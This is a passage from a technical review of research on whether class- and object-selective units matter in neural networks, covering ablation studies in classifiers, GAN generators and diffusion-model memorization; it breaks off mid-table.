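Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ran tests with and without retraining, so we can see how much retraining can hide. They trained classifiers to identify linguistic properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the activations of a translation model. They ranked the model's neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier, then kept only the highest- or lowest-ranked ones. The table gives accuracy for English parts of speech, where the full classifier reached 93.5 percent.

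| Neurons kept | Same classifier, others zeroed | New classifier trained on these neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |
| Top 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5 | 87.2 |

The top tenth of the neurons did 54 points better than the bottom tenth without retraining, but only 8.5 points better with it. The neurons that the original classifier barely used still had most of the information, and a new classifier could learn to use it. So the small losses that Donnelly and Roegiest found after retraining don't show that the original classifier hardly relied on the sentiment neuron.

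These results concern classifiers that the researchers attached to the translation model, which does not use the classifiers' weights to translate. Dalvi and colleagues therefore also removed neurons from the model itself and measured translation quality with BLEU, which rates how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

For comparison, they also ranked the neurons without linguistic labels. They trained several translation models on different data and ranked a neuron highly if its activity closely matched that of some neuron in another model. Removing the top 50 neurons in this ranking, 2.5 percent of the total, lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5.

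Removing neurons in the order of the linguistic rankings did less damage than starting from the top of the second ranking, but more than starting from the bottom. Neurons associated with linguistic properties therefore mattered for translation, though not the most. The comparison with the bottom of the second ranking is lenient, because the neurons there were especially unimportant. A comparison with random neurons would be a fairer test of whether linguistic selectivity predicts importance.

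Leavitt and Morcos say Dalvi's results are hard to reconcile with those of Donnelly and Roegiest. Much of the conflict disappears if we distinguish what a trained classifier uses from what a new one could learn to use.

Ukita found that orientation-selective units matter more than others, but Leavitt and Morcos point out that orientation is much less abstract than a class such as "bedroom". Edges occur in photographs of every class, so a unit that responds strongly to vertical edges may have a class selectivity index near zero and still be useful for many classes. Removing it could therefore noticeably reduce overall accuracy.

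### Units that respond to faces

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared several measures of face selectivity with the effects of removing feature maps. They used a VGG-16 trained to recognize both individual faces and objects. This network suited the comparison because it has a distinct set of feature maps whose removal impairs face recognition in particular.

They used four measures of face selectivity. One is a ratio index, which counts a unit as face-selective if it responds at least about twice as strongly to faces as to other images. Another is d′, the difference between the average responses to faces and to other images, divided by the spread of the responses. The other two are statistical tests of whether a unit prefers faces. The share of units counted as face-selective depended heavily on the measure. Among single positions within feature maps, it was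 up to 20 percent with the ratio index and at most 3 percent with the others. Among whole feature maps, d′ gave the highest share, up to 35 percent.

None of the four measures agreed well with the ranking from removals. In the last convolutional layer, the ratio index came closest, with a correlation of −0.29. (The sign is probably negative because the most selective map has the lowest rank number, 1.) The squared correlation is 0.08, so the two rankings have little in common. Like the class selectivity index, all four measures stay the same when a unit's activations are multiplied by 100, and they leave out the weights that carry the activations onward.

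Lado and Dobs used each of the four measures to select 96 feature maps, then trained classifiers to recognize individual faces from each set. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four. Like the linear probes of Hayne and colleagues, the classifiers could extract much the same information from different sets of units, regardless of how important those units were to the network.

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) report a much clearer effect. They adapted a model that processes images, sound and text, giving its units positions on a two-dimensional sheet and training nearby units to respond alike. Clusters of units became selective for faces, bodies, scenes and other categories, somewhat like those in the human brain.

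Suppressing the top 10 percent of face-selective units in the part of the model that processes images reduced its accuracy at identifying faces to nearly zero, but left its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing the units selective for bodies, scenes or objects had only a modest effect on faces. Pushing 15 percent of the face-selective units toward their typical response to faces caused the opposite error, with the model reporting faces in nearly all images.

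The two studies are compatible because Lado and Dobs tested whether selectivity ranks single feature maps by importance, while AlKhamissi and colleagues tested whether a large group of selective units matters. A group chosen by a poor ranking can still be important. Suppose selectivity and importance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.29. About 21 percent of the most selective tenth of units would then also be among the most important tenth, compared with 10 percent by chance. In a layer of 512 feature maps, the 51 most selective would include about 11 of the 51 most important. Removing all 51 could do serious damage, especially since it would also remove many of the units that might have compensated for each other's loss.

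The intervention was also stronger than an ordinary ablation, which fixes units at a constant. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the difference between each unit's average responses to faces and to other categories, then subtracted a multiple of that difference from the unit's activation. If a unit averages 5 on faces and 3 on everything else, subtracting the difference once lowers its average response to faces to 3, the same as its original average for other images. Subtracting it three times lowers the response to −1, so the unit provides evidence against a face. Some of the collapse in face identification may have come from this evidence, and zeroing the same units might do less damage.

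## Could a network do without selective units altogether?

Suppressing a trained model's face-selective units can almost destroy its ability to identify faces. This shows that the model relies on those units, but not that every model that identifies faces well must have them. A single network that does just as well without selective units would refute that broader claim.

### Changing the units but not the function

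A simple mathematical argument suggests such counterexamples might be easy to find. Suppose a network's last hidden layer has two units, A and B, and the network labels a photograph "bedroom" if 2A − 2B is positive and "beach" if it is negative. We can replace the two units with C = 0.8A + 0.6B and D = 0.8B − 0.6A, which rotates the axes by about 37 degrees, and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation.

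| Unit | Average on bedrooms | Average on beaches | Class selectivity index | Weight toward "bedroom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.14 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0.14 | −2 |
| C | 5 | 4.8 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 1.4 | 1.00 | −2.8 |

With A and B, the average bedroom gets 2 × 4 − 2 × 3 = 2. With C and D it gets 0.4 × 5 − 2.8 × 0, which is also 2. The average beach gets −2 either way. In general, if *h* holds a layer's activations, *W* the next layer's weights and *R* a rotation, then

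$$Wh = (WR^{\top})(Rh)$$

so every output stays the same for every photograph. Yet the first version has two units with almost no selectivity, and the second has a unit that responds only to beaches.

The effect of ablation also depends on the choice of axes. Without D, the average beach scores 1.92 and gets the label "bedroom". A has a selectivity index of only 0.14, but the network still needs it, because without it the average bedroom scores −6 and gets the label "beach".

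The argument is weaker for real networks because of the nonlinearity. The rotation above comes after the ReLU, and moving it in front of the ReLU changes the function. If A and B receive sums of 4 and −3, the ReLU passes on 4 and 0. Rotating first turns the sums into 1.4 and −4.8, so the ReLU passes on 1.4 and 0, and rotating back gives 1.12 and 0.84 instead of 4 and 0. D is also negative whenever A is large enough compared with B, and no ReLU unit can output a negative number. So although the rotated version computes the same function, it isn't another ReLU network with the same layers.

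The nonlinearity also seems to make single units special. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, using activation functions that act along directions other than the individual units. After training, the activations clustered around those directions and did not align with the units.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that the nonlinearity can restrict the choice of units. Suppose that a linear map converts one network's activations into another's at two consecutive layers. Then every unit in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity affects the task has a counterpart in the other network, identical except for scale. If the task requires at least *m* such units and the layer has *d* units, at least *m*/*d* of them have a match. For a task that requires 30 such units, a layer of 100 could have 70 without a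 match, so networks with spare units have more freedom than minimal ones. The theorem doesn't show that the matched units respond to classes. It also doesn't rule out an unselective network whose activations are not a linear transformation of an ordinary network's.

Splitting units in a linear step of a real model can change their apparent selectivity without changing the function. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits each unit of a layer into several subunits by dividing its incoming weights according to which earlier units drive its strongest responses. The subunits add up exactly to the original unit. In DINOv2, an image model, accuracy stayed at 84.3 percent after the split, while a score for the similarity among the images that most activate a unit rose from 36.2 to 64.9.

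Even for the same task, whether training produces a neuron for a single data point can depend on how the data are laid out. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes small ReLU networks that learn to label four data points. The hidden layer represents the points with two neurons if a wide gap separates the two labels along one direction, and with four, one for each point, if the gap is narrow.

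### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos looked for a counterexample directly, by training image classifiers with a penalty on selectivity. They added one term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the network's probability for class *c*. In the second term, $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity index, averaged over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. Training minimizes the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ encourages it. When $\alpha$ is zero, training is ordinary.

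They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For each setting they trained 20 copies from different random starts. The table compares the penalized networks with ordinary ones.

| Network | Average selectivity index | Change in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 to 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
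| ResNet20 | 0.22 to about 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 to about 0.01 | About −2 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 to about 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 to 0.03 | About −1 |

A unit with an index of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its top class as to the others. At 0.12 the ratio is about 1.3, and at 0.01 it is 1.02, which is almost no preference. The results were similar with a second measure of selectivity, the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to a single class.

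Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest positive $\alpha$, and a large $\alpha$ reduced ResNet18's accuracy from 51.6 percent to about 25 percent. Raising selectivity also left many units in ResNet20 permanently inactive, but those units don't fully explain the loss, because accuracy still collapsed when Leavitt and Morcos switched to a variant of ReLU that keeps units from becoming permanently inactive.

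The results are strong evidence that these classifiers can do without most of the selectivity they normally learn, but weaker evidence that normal selectivity is harmful. Only ResNet18 improved, and many kinds of penalty help a network trained on few images. Tiny ImageNet has 500 per class. However, the general benefit of adding a penalty can't be the whole explanation, since the opposite penalty hurt performance.

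A unit with an index near zero may still respond to particular shapes within each class, and several such units together can identify the class.

### Did the selectivity move to combinations of units?

A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its selectivity from single units into combinations of units. In the example, units A and B each have a selectivity index of 0.14, but the combination D has an index of 1.

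Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the penalty had only rotated the networks' activations. They first used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of two networks' units that correlate best. Their version gives a distance of zero if one network's activations are a rotation of the other's. Even networks trained in the same way differ somewhat, so the team measured the distances among the 20 penalized copies as a baseline, then compared each penalized copy with each ordinary one. If the penalty had only caused a rotation, the two sets of distances should have been similar. Instead, the penalized networks were further from the ordinary ones than from each other at every penalty strength except the weakest in ResNet18.

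The CCA result shows that the penalty did more than rotate the activations, but it does not show that the penalty eliminated selectivity. The second test searched each layer for the rotation whose axes were most selective on average. This average also fell as the penalty grew, so most of the selectivity had apparently not just moved into combinations of units. But a few highly selective combinations could survive without raising the average much.

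In the last two convolutional layers, the best axes were about as selective with the penalty as without it. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that closeness to the output limited the penalty's effect. Some selectivity has to survive there because each class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, and in a good classifier the score for "bedroom" is usually higher on bedrooms than on other photographs. The classifier therefore needs a direction in that layer, meaning a weighted combination of units, that is selective for bedrooms, though it may not need a single unit that is.

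### What the accuracy figures leave open

The finding concerns only hidden units, because the penalty did not apply to the output layer, which has one unit per class and must be selective for the network to work. The effect also depended on depth. When Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity only in the first three layers, accuracy rose in ResNet18 and barely changed in ResNet20. When they penalized it only in the last three, ResNet18 gained less than half a point, and only with a weak penalty, while ResNet20 lost accuracy.

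They also report only overall accuracy, so the 2 points that ResNet20 lost with almost no selectivity could be 2 points in each of the ten classes or 20 points in one. There is no particular reason to expect such a concentrated loss, since the penalty doesn't target any class, but Hooker and colleagues found that pruning, which doesn't target classes either, mainly harmed a small subset of them.

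Two networks that are equally accurate on ordinary test images can differ in how well they handle altered ones. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes a later study by Leavitt and Morcos in which less selective networks were more robust to natural changes in the images, while more selective ones could be more robust to some adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. The best level of selectivity may therefore depend on which kinds of changes the network has to handle.

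A successful network without selective units does not show that ordinary networks don't use theirs. The network with the waterfall unit was trained without a penalty on selectivity, and its later weights developed with that unit in place. Removing the unit makes this network stop recognizing half of its waterfall photographs, even if another network could have learned to recognize them without such a unit.

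In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos suggest that class selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring" for understanding how networks function. That warning is reasonable for anyone looking for a principle that all good classifiers share, but it goes too far for someone who wants to know how one particular network recognizes waterfalls. They also propose a test that would address this second question, which compares the damage from silencing single units selective for a feature with the damage from silencing combinations of units that are jointly selective for it. If silencing the combinations does more damage, the network relies more on selectivity spread across units than on selectivity within single units.

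### A use for selectivity early in training

It is odd that networks learn selectivity if they can do without so much of it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, looked for the reason. They followed ResNet-50 through its 90 epochs of training on ImageNet, where an epoch is one pass through all the training images.

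Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's main stages during the first epoch. In the first three stages it then fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level, while in the last stage it stayed high. Ablating the selective units of the early stages did more damage in the first epochs than later, although the trend was less clear in the second stage. Even in those first epochs, ablating random units in these stages did more damage than ablating selective ones.

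The team then applied the selectivity penalty to the first three stages, starting at different times. They set $\alpha$ to −20, a far stronger penalty than the classifiers in the earlier study could tolerate.

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, without a break | Much lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1 or any later start up to epoch 5 | Close to an ordinary network |
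| Only during the first four epochs | Lower at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity in these stages is necessary early in training and is later mostly a leftover. They speculate that selectivity starts as a shortcut. Activations in different layers were much more alike in the first epochs than later, so the last layers may have been able to pass on crude class information from the early ones until the network learned something better.

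In the last row of the table, a network that missed its early period of selectivity still caught up once the penalty ended. Together, the results suggest that a network needs some time when it is free to be selective, and that the first epoch is the most efficient time but not the only possible one.

The strength of the penalty may also matter. With $\alpha$ at −20, an average index of 0.4 adds 8.0 to the loss, while guessing among 1,000 classes gives a cross-entropy loss of 6.9. At the start of training, the network may have been able to reduce its loss more by lowering selectivity than by learning to classify. A penalty with $\alpha$ at −1, the value that worked best for ResNet18 in the earlier study, had little effect, whether it began at the start or at epoch 5.

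Ranadive and colleagues looked at individual classes in one way, by counting how often the network predicted each one. Penalized networks predicted a few classes too often in the first epochs, but the imbalance soon disappeared. The check used only the average count for the five most frequently predicted classes, so it would not reveal that the network had stopped recognizing one class.

### Recovery after retraining

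An experimenter can also let a network specialize, then destroy the specialization and see whether the network recovers. Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, did this with a VGG16 trained to recognize 1,714 people's faces and 423 categories of objects. For each task, they took the 20 percent of feature maps in the last convolutional layer whose removal did the most harm. These "face units" and "object units" are defined by how much the network relies on them, so they are not necessarily the units with the highest selectivity scores.

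Ablating the face units reduced accuracy on faces from 92.5 to 30.5 percent. Miao and Dobs then retrained the network, letting the ablated units recover in some runs and keeping them off in others. In both cases, accuracy on faces returned to or exceeded its original level, as long as the retraining included faces. The network recovered fully on both tasks even when the face units and the object units all stayed off.

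A network can rely entirely on one selective unit and still learn to manage without it. Suppose that two units both respond to faces, but the next layer gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. Ablating the first unit ruins face recognition, because no other information about faces reaches the output while the weights stay fixed. Retraining can raise the second weight to 1 and restore the performance. Ablation with fixed weights therefore measures what the network uses now, and retraining after ablation measures what the remaining units could learn to do.

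Recovery also doesn't show that the network learned to recognize faces without specialized units. Miao and Dobs did not identify which units took over, and they note that new face units could have formed. The original object units don't seem to have switched to recognizing faces. After retraining with the face units permanently off, ablating those object units harmed object recognition about as much as before. Face units in earlier layers may also have survived, because the ablations covered only one layer.

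When the ablated units were free to recover, they often returned to their old function. The object units did so in every condition, and the face units did so more when the network had to relearn both tasks at once. Miao and Dobs suggest that reusing old units may be the fastest way to relearn a hard task. Specialization would then be an efficient solution, even though those particular units would not be necessary.

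### Newer attempts to raise or lower selectivity

Language model researchers have a similar debate about "monosemantic" neurons, which respond to a single concept. That concept need not be a class, so the results on class selectivity don't directly apply. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) introduced a method for suppressing such neurons during training, on the view that ordinary training already reduces their number. The method detects them by looking for rare activations far from a neuron's usual value. *Unboxing the Black Box* cites one study in which less monosemanticity improved performance and another in which more monosemanticity was associated with greater capacity, and describes the question as unsettled.

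Some recent image classifiers instead assign units to classes deliberately. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave each class its own group of neurons. They trained each layer separately rather than by backpropagation, the standard method, which passes an error signal back through the network. The table compares their method's accuracy, in percent, with that of a similar layer-by-layer method that does not assign neurons to classes.

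| Training method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 87.9 | 91.7 | 65.9 |
| Layer by layer, no class groups | 74.9 | 66.7 | 48.7 |
| Layer by layer, one group per class | 75.8 | 68.4 | 49.9 |

The method with class groups did worse than backpropagation by 12 to 23 points, but so did the method without them. The gap therefore probably comes from training layer by layer and not from specialization. The small advantage of the class groups over the other method isn't clear evidence for specialization either, because only the method with class groups uses class labels to train the hidden layers.

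Accuracy also depends on how units are assigned to classes. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) compared a fixed assignment of feature maps to classes with one learned during training. In a VGG network, the learned assignment reached 82.5 percent accuracy with 60 percent of the usual number of feature maps, compared with 81.3 percent for the fixed one. Assigning units to classes in advance may reduce accuracy in a way that more flexible specialization would not.

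The value of selectivity can also depend on what each unit can compute. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) studied networks that recognize spoken digits and gestures. Making each unit selective by connecting it to a limited part of the input, such as a band of sound frequencies, helped networks of simple units. As the units gained internal memory, the advantage disappeared for spoken digits and shrank for gestures.

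## Why does removing units seem to do more in image generators than in classifiers?

Most of the networks in the dispute over selectivity classify images. Removing units seems to have a larger effect in networks that generate images, where switching off a few units can remove many of the trees from a picture or stop a model from copying a photograph it has memorized. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because much of it comes from how researchers chose the units and what they measured afterward. A classifier can lose just as much when researchers choose units and measure the effects in the same way.

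### From random numbers to a picture

The best-known experiments use generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the generator can make images without the discriminator.

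The generators that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020 pass 512 random numbers through 15 convolutional layers. The first layers each have 512 feature maps with 4 × 4 positions. Later layers have fewer but larger maps, and the last one produces the colors of a 256 × 256 image. One generator was trained on 1.26 million photographs of churches and another on 2.21 million photographs of kitchens. The photographs had no labels for trees, doors or ovens.

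When a classifier processes a photograph of a tree, a tree unit responds to a tree that is already there, so removing the unit can only change the label. In a generator, a tree unit is active before there is any tree, and its activation is part of the computation that draws one, so removing the unit can change the picture.

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) matched units to objects by overlap, as researchers do for classifiers, but used the objects in the generated image instead of an input image. In a dining-room generator, one unit matched tables with an overlap score of 0.34, although the tables varied in color, material, shape and viewpoint. Altogether, 31 of the 512 units in its layer matched tables or table parts. In a living-room generator, 65 units in one layer matched sofas.

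Units that match objects are most common in a generator's middle layers. Units in the first layer match almost nothing recognizable, and those in the last layers match materials, edges and colors. In the classifier that Bau and colleagues studied, units that match objects were most common in the last convolutional layers.

More realistic generators also had more units that matched objects, parts or materials. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of the same generator and found that one change to the training increased the variety of what units matched by more than 40 percent. But an association across three models does not show that a generator needs such units. Leavitt and Morcos could test whether classifiers need selective units because they trained new classifiers with a penalty on selectivity.

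A match between a unit and an object doesn't show that the unit causes the object to appear either. Something in an earlier layer could activate the unit and also produce the object by another route. Ablating the unit can distinguish these possibilities.

### Removing trees and adding doors

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in one layer of the church generator by how well they matched trees, then set the top 20 to zero. Across 10,000 random images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3 percent. Trees became fewer and smaller, while buildings and other objects stayed the same. This was the effect of removing 20 units together, about 4 percent of the layer, and almost half of the tree area remained.

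Single units were less decisive. One unit in the kitchen generator matched windows, and a threshold on its peak activation predicted with 78.2 percent accuracy whether an image would contain a large window. But the generator often produced large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units could presumably produce them too.

When a tree disappeared, the generator showed the walls and windows that the tree would have hidden. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had already computed the hidden parts of the building. Later layers may instead fill the gap with whatever suits the surroundings once the tree signal is gone. Either way, the picture still looks realistic, so losing the tree might barely change a measure of general image quality.

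The 2018 study used a more direct way to choose units. Bau and colleagues defined the average causal effect of a set of units *U* on an object class *c* as

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $x_i$ is the image with the units forced on, $x_a$ is the image with them set to zero, and $s_c$ marks where the object appears. If doors cover 6 percent of the average picture with the units on and 1 percent with them off, the effect is 5 percentage points. The researchers then divide by how much of the picture the object normally covers, so that they can compare rare objects with common ones.

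There are more than 10<sup>35</sup> ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to try, so the researchers gave each unit a strength between 0 and 1. They adjusted all the strengths together to maximize the effect, with a penalty that favored small sets, and kept the 20 units with the highest strengths.

Forcing units on can add an object, but only in some places. Bau and colleagues activated 20 door units at one position after another in the church generator. A door appeared on walls, especially where there was already a window, and its size and style suited the building. Almost nothing happened in the sky or on a tree.

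In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues tracked the same kind of change through the generator. The change grew through the layers to a peak at the twelfth, and it affected the final features more near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore combine the door signal with information about the surroundings, and the door units cannot produce a door on their own.

### Objects that stay in the picture

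Some objects are hard to remove. In a generator of conference rooms, Bau and colleagues chose 20 units for each of several objects and removed one set at a time. Across 1,000 images, this erased most of the area covered by people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser, but they rarely disappeared.

The same object can also be easy to remove from one kind of scene and hard to remove from another. Windows mostly vanished from conference rooms, but they were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that this depends on how optional the generator has learned the object to be in that kind of scene. Only some conference rooms have curtains, but chairs are part of what makes a room a conference room, and building codes require windows in bedrooms.

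If nearly every training photograph contains chairs, the later layers could learn to draw them by default, without a signal from particular units. Setting 20 units to zero would then not stop the network from drawing chairs.

Redundancy might also explain the persistent chairs. The dining room generator had 31 units that matched tables. If the conference room generator has a similar number for chairs, removing 20 would leave about 11 to draw smaller or fewer chairs, which is roughly what happened. Removing more chair units would test this. It would favor redundancy if the chairs kept shrinking until they disappeared, and a default if they stopped shrinking. Both explanations are conjectures, and both could be partly right.

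### Units that draw flaws

Some units seem to produce visual flaws, such as smears and distorted patches. To find them, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that most activated each unit. In about ten minutes, they identified 20 "artifact" units among the 512 in one layer. They then set these units to zero and measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better.

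| Units removed | FID | Share of comparisons in which people preferred the changed image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

A short version of the study, *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), gives different figures with the same pattern. Removing the artifact units lowered the FID from 52.87 to 32.11, while removing random units lowered it only to 52.27.

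FID plays roughly the part for generators that overall accuracy plays for classifiers. To calculate it, researchers pass real and generated images through a trained image network and compare the features it computes:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term compares the average features of the real images, $\mu_r$, with those of the generated ones, $\mu_g$. The second uses the covariance matrices, each written $\Sigma$, to compare how the features vary. The formula has no term for trees or any other object.

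FID can be even less sensitive to a rare fault than overall accuracy is, because its first term squares the difference between the average features of real and generated images. Suppose a fault lowers one feature from 5 to 0. If it occurs in one image in 100, the average falls by 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to the first term. If it occurs in half the images, the average falls by 2.5, which adds 6.25. A fault that is 50 times as common therefore contributes 2,500 times as much.

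The large improvement from removing artifact units is partly due to the choice of images. Bau and colleagues calculated the FID on 10,000 images that strongly activated the artifact units, and flaws should be most common in those images. The improvement would probably be smaller on a random sample.

Later work showed limits to this kind of repair. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) labeled images by hand and found visible flaws in about 17 percent of generated churches, 39 percent of faces and 41 percent of bedrooms. Each type of flaw was connected with several units. Removing the 20 units ranked most defective fixed some images but left others with a hole in a church wall or a faulty texture. The texture improved only when the team picked out 15 units connected with that fault.

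As Tousi and colleagues removed more units, a stain in one picture shrank, but the trees and the church deteriorated and the FID rose steeply. Generators thus seem to tolerate losing a few random units much as classifiers do, and to break down when they lose too many.

FID can also miss errors in the objects themselves. *Investigating Object Compositionality in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) tested generators on images that should each contain three digits. The generator with the best FID had a design that prevented it from consistently drawing three.

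Measuring each kind of object separately avoids this problem, much as measuring each class separately does for classifiers. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compared the area that each kind of object covers in real and generated images. One generator of bedrooms produced too few beds, curtains and cushions, while a newer one came close to the real proportions. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), these experiments showed that generators tend to leave out certain kinds of objects entirely instead of drawing them badly.

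### How much of the difference is real?

Bau and colleagues (2020) studied both a generator and a classifier, and removed 20 of the 512 units in one layer of each.

| | Scene classifier | Church generator |
|---|---|---|
| How they chose the 20 units | By the damage to one class when they removed each unit alone | By overlap with trees in the image |
| What they measured | Accuracy at telling that class from all others | Area covered by trees |
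| Result | 53.0% accuracy on average, where guessing gives 50% | 53.3% less tree area |

The two percentages are similar only by coincidence. The classifier lost nearly all of its ability to recognize the class, while the generator still drew almost half of its tree area. By this comparison, removing units did more in the classifier, but the comparison is inexact because the tasks differ and the researchers chose the classifier's units by the damage they caused. In the 2018 study, they also chose a generator's units by their effect, and removing those units erased most of the people, curtains and windows. Small sets of units can be crucial in both kinds of network.

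The best-supported explanation for the apparent difference is that the generator experiments measure how much of the targeted object disappears, whereas Morcos and colleagues averaged the damage over all classes. If trees cover 15 percent of a typical church picture, losing 53.3 percent of them changes only 8 percent of the picture, and most of that area still looks like a plausible building. The ski resort experiment tested the effect of the measure directly. Removing one set of 20 units nearly destroyed recognition of one class but barely changed overall accuracy.

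The choice of units also matters. Researchers who remove tree units and count trees choose the units most likely to affect the count, while Morcos and colleagues removed every unit in turn, whatever it responded to. In the artifact experiment, removing 20 chosen units changed the FID by 16 points, while removing 20 random ones changed it by 0.01. Removing random groups of units from a classifier also usually damages a class much less than removing units chosen for that class.

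A third possibility is that an image can change by degrees, as when a tree loses a few branches, while a label either changes or doesn't. *Self-Supervised GAN Compression* (2020) makes this argument about shrinking networks, and adds that a generator has to produce a whole image, which has far more detail to get wrong than a label.

Some evidence suggests that generators and classifiers need different pruning methods. *Content-Aware GAN Compression* (2021) removed 30 percent of the feature maps from each layer of an image generator and then retrained it. Removing the least active maps, a method developed for classifiers, gave an FID of 7.9, worse than the 6.2 from removing random ones. Perhaps some of the least active maps produce objects that rarely appear. However, the result shows only that this way of ranking maps transfers badly to generators, not that generators are more sensitive to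 losing a unit.

The use of graded measures cannot be the main explanation. Morcos and colleagues measured the change in loss, which is also graded, and still found that selective units were no more important than others. The classifier experiment in the table counted only right and wrong answers, yet it found a near-total collapse in accuracy. Graded measures may still help explain why removing a single unit could visibly change a picture without changing a label. A fair test would remove single units from both kinds of network and use a graded measure of the targeted object or class in each.

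The order of cause and effect is the most interesting explanation, but also the least tested. Everything in the final image has to pass through each layer of the generator, just as everything that affects the label has to pass through each layer of a simple classifier. So the fact that the tree doesn't exist yet when a generator's tree units act isn't enough to show that the generator depends more on them. In both networks, the effect of removing units depends on how the layer distributes information across its units.

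A match between a unit and an object means something different in a generator than in a classifier, because a generator's units come before the image. In a classifier, a match with trees shows what activates the unit, but the unit's effect on the label depends on the weights that follow. In a generator, the match is a correlation between the unit and trees in the output, which are what the experimenter will count. It should therefore predict the effect of removal better. To test this, researchers could rank single units by their overlap with an object, in both a generator and a classifier, and compare how well the rankings predict the damage.

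### Memorized images in diffusion models

Most newer image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it over many steps until an image remains. In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and cross-attention layers pass these numbers to the network that removes the noise.

Some prompts make Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduce a training image almost exactly, whatever noise it starts from. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched for the neurons responsible, using 500 prompts that lead to full or partial copies. For each prompt, they set neurons with unusually high activations to zero, zeroing more until the signs of copying disappeared. They then switched these neurons back on, layer by layer and then one at a time, and kept as candidates only those that brought the copying back.

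Prompts that led to exact copies had a median of four neurons. For 28 prompts, a single neuron was enough. Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the typical similarity between the output and the original image from 0.83 to 0.09, while removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.80. Prompts that reproduced only the general composition of an image had a median of 21 neurons, and about a third had 50 or more.

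These counts include only the neurons needed to interrupt the copying, not all the neurons that take part in it. Without the second stage, the median for exact copies was 26.5 neurons, and some of the discarded neurons may also have contributed. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe the neurons as triggers and say that other parts of the network carry out the copying.

They also blocked up to 750 neurons at once and found almost no change in FID on ordinary prompts. This is good evidence that image quality stays similar, but it doesn't show that the neurons have no other use. Blocking as many random neurons didn't noticeably change FID either, and some of those presumably do something. One of the memorization neurons was associated with pictures of people, and a small decline in one kind of picture might not show up in an average over many kinds.

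*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), a later study by a team that included several of the same researchers, challenged the idea that the memorized images are located in a few neurons. The team repeated the removals, then used a computer search to look for other inputs that would still produce the images. They also tested Wanda, which removes individual weights instead of whole neurons. The table shows the share of memorized images that the model could still reproduce in at least one of ten attempts.

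| Change to the model | With the original prompt | With other inputs |
|---|---|---|
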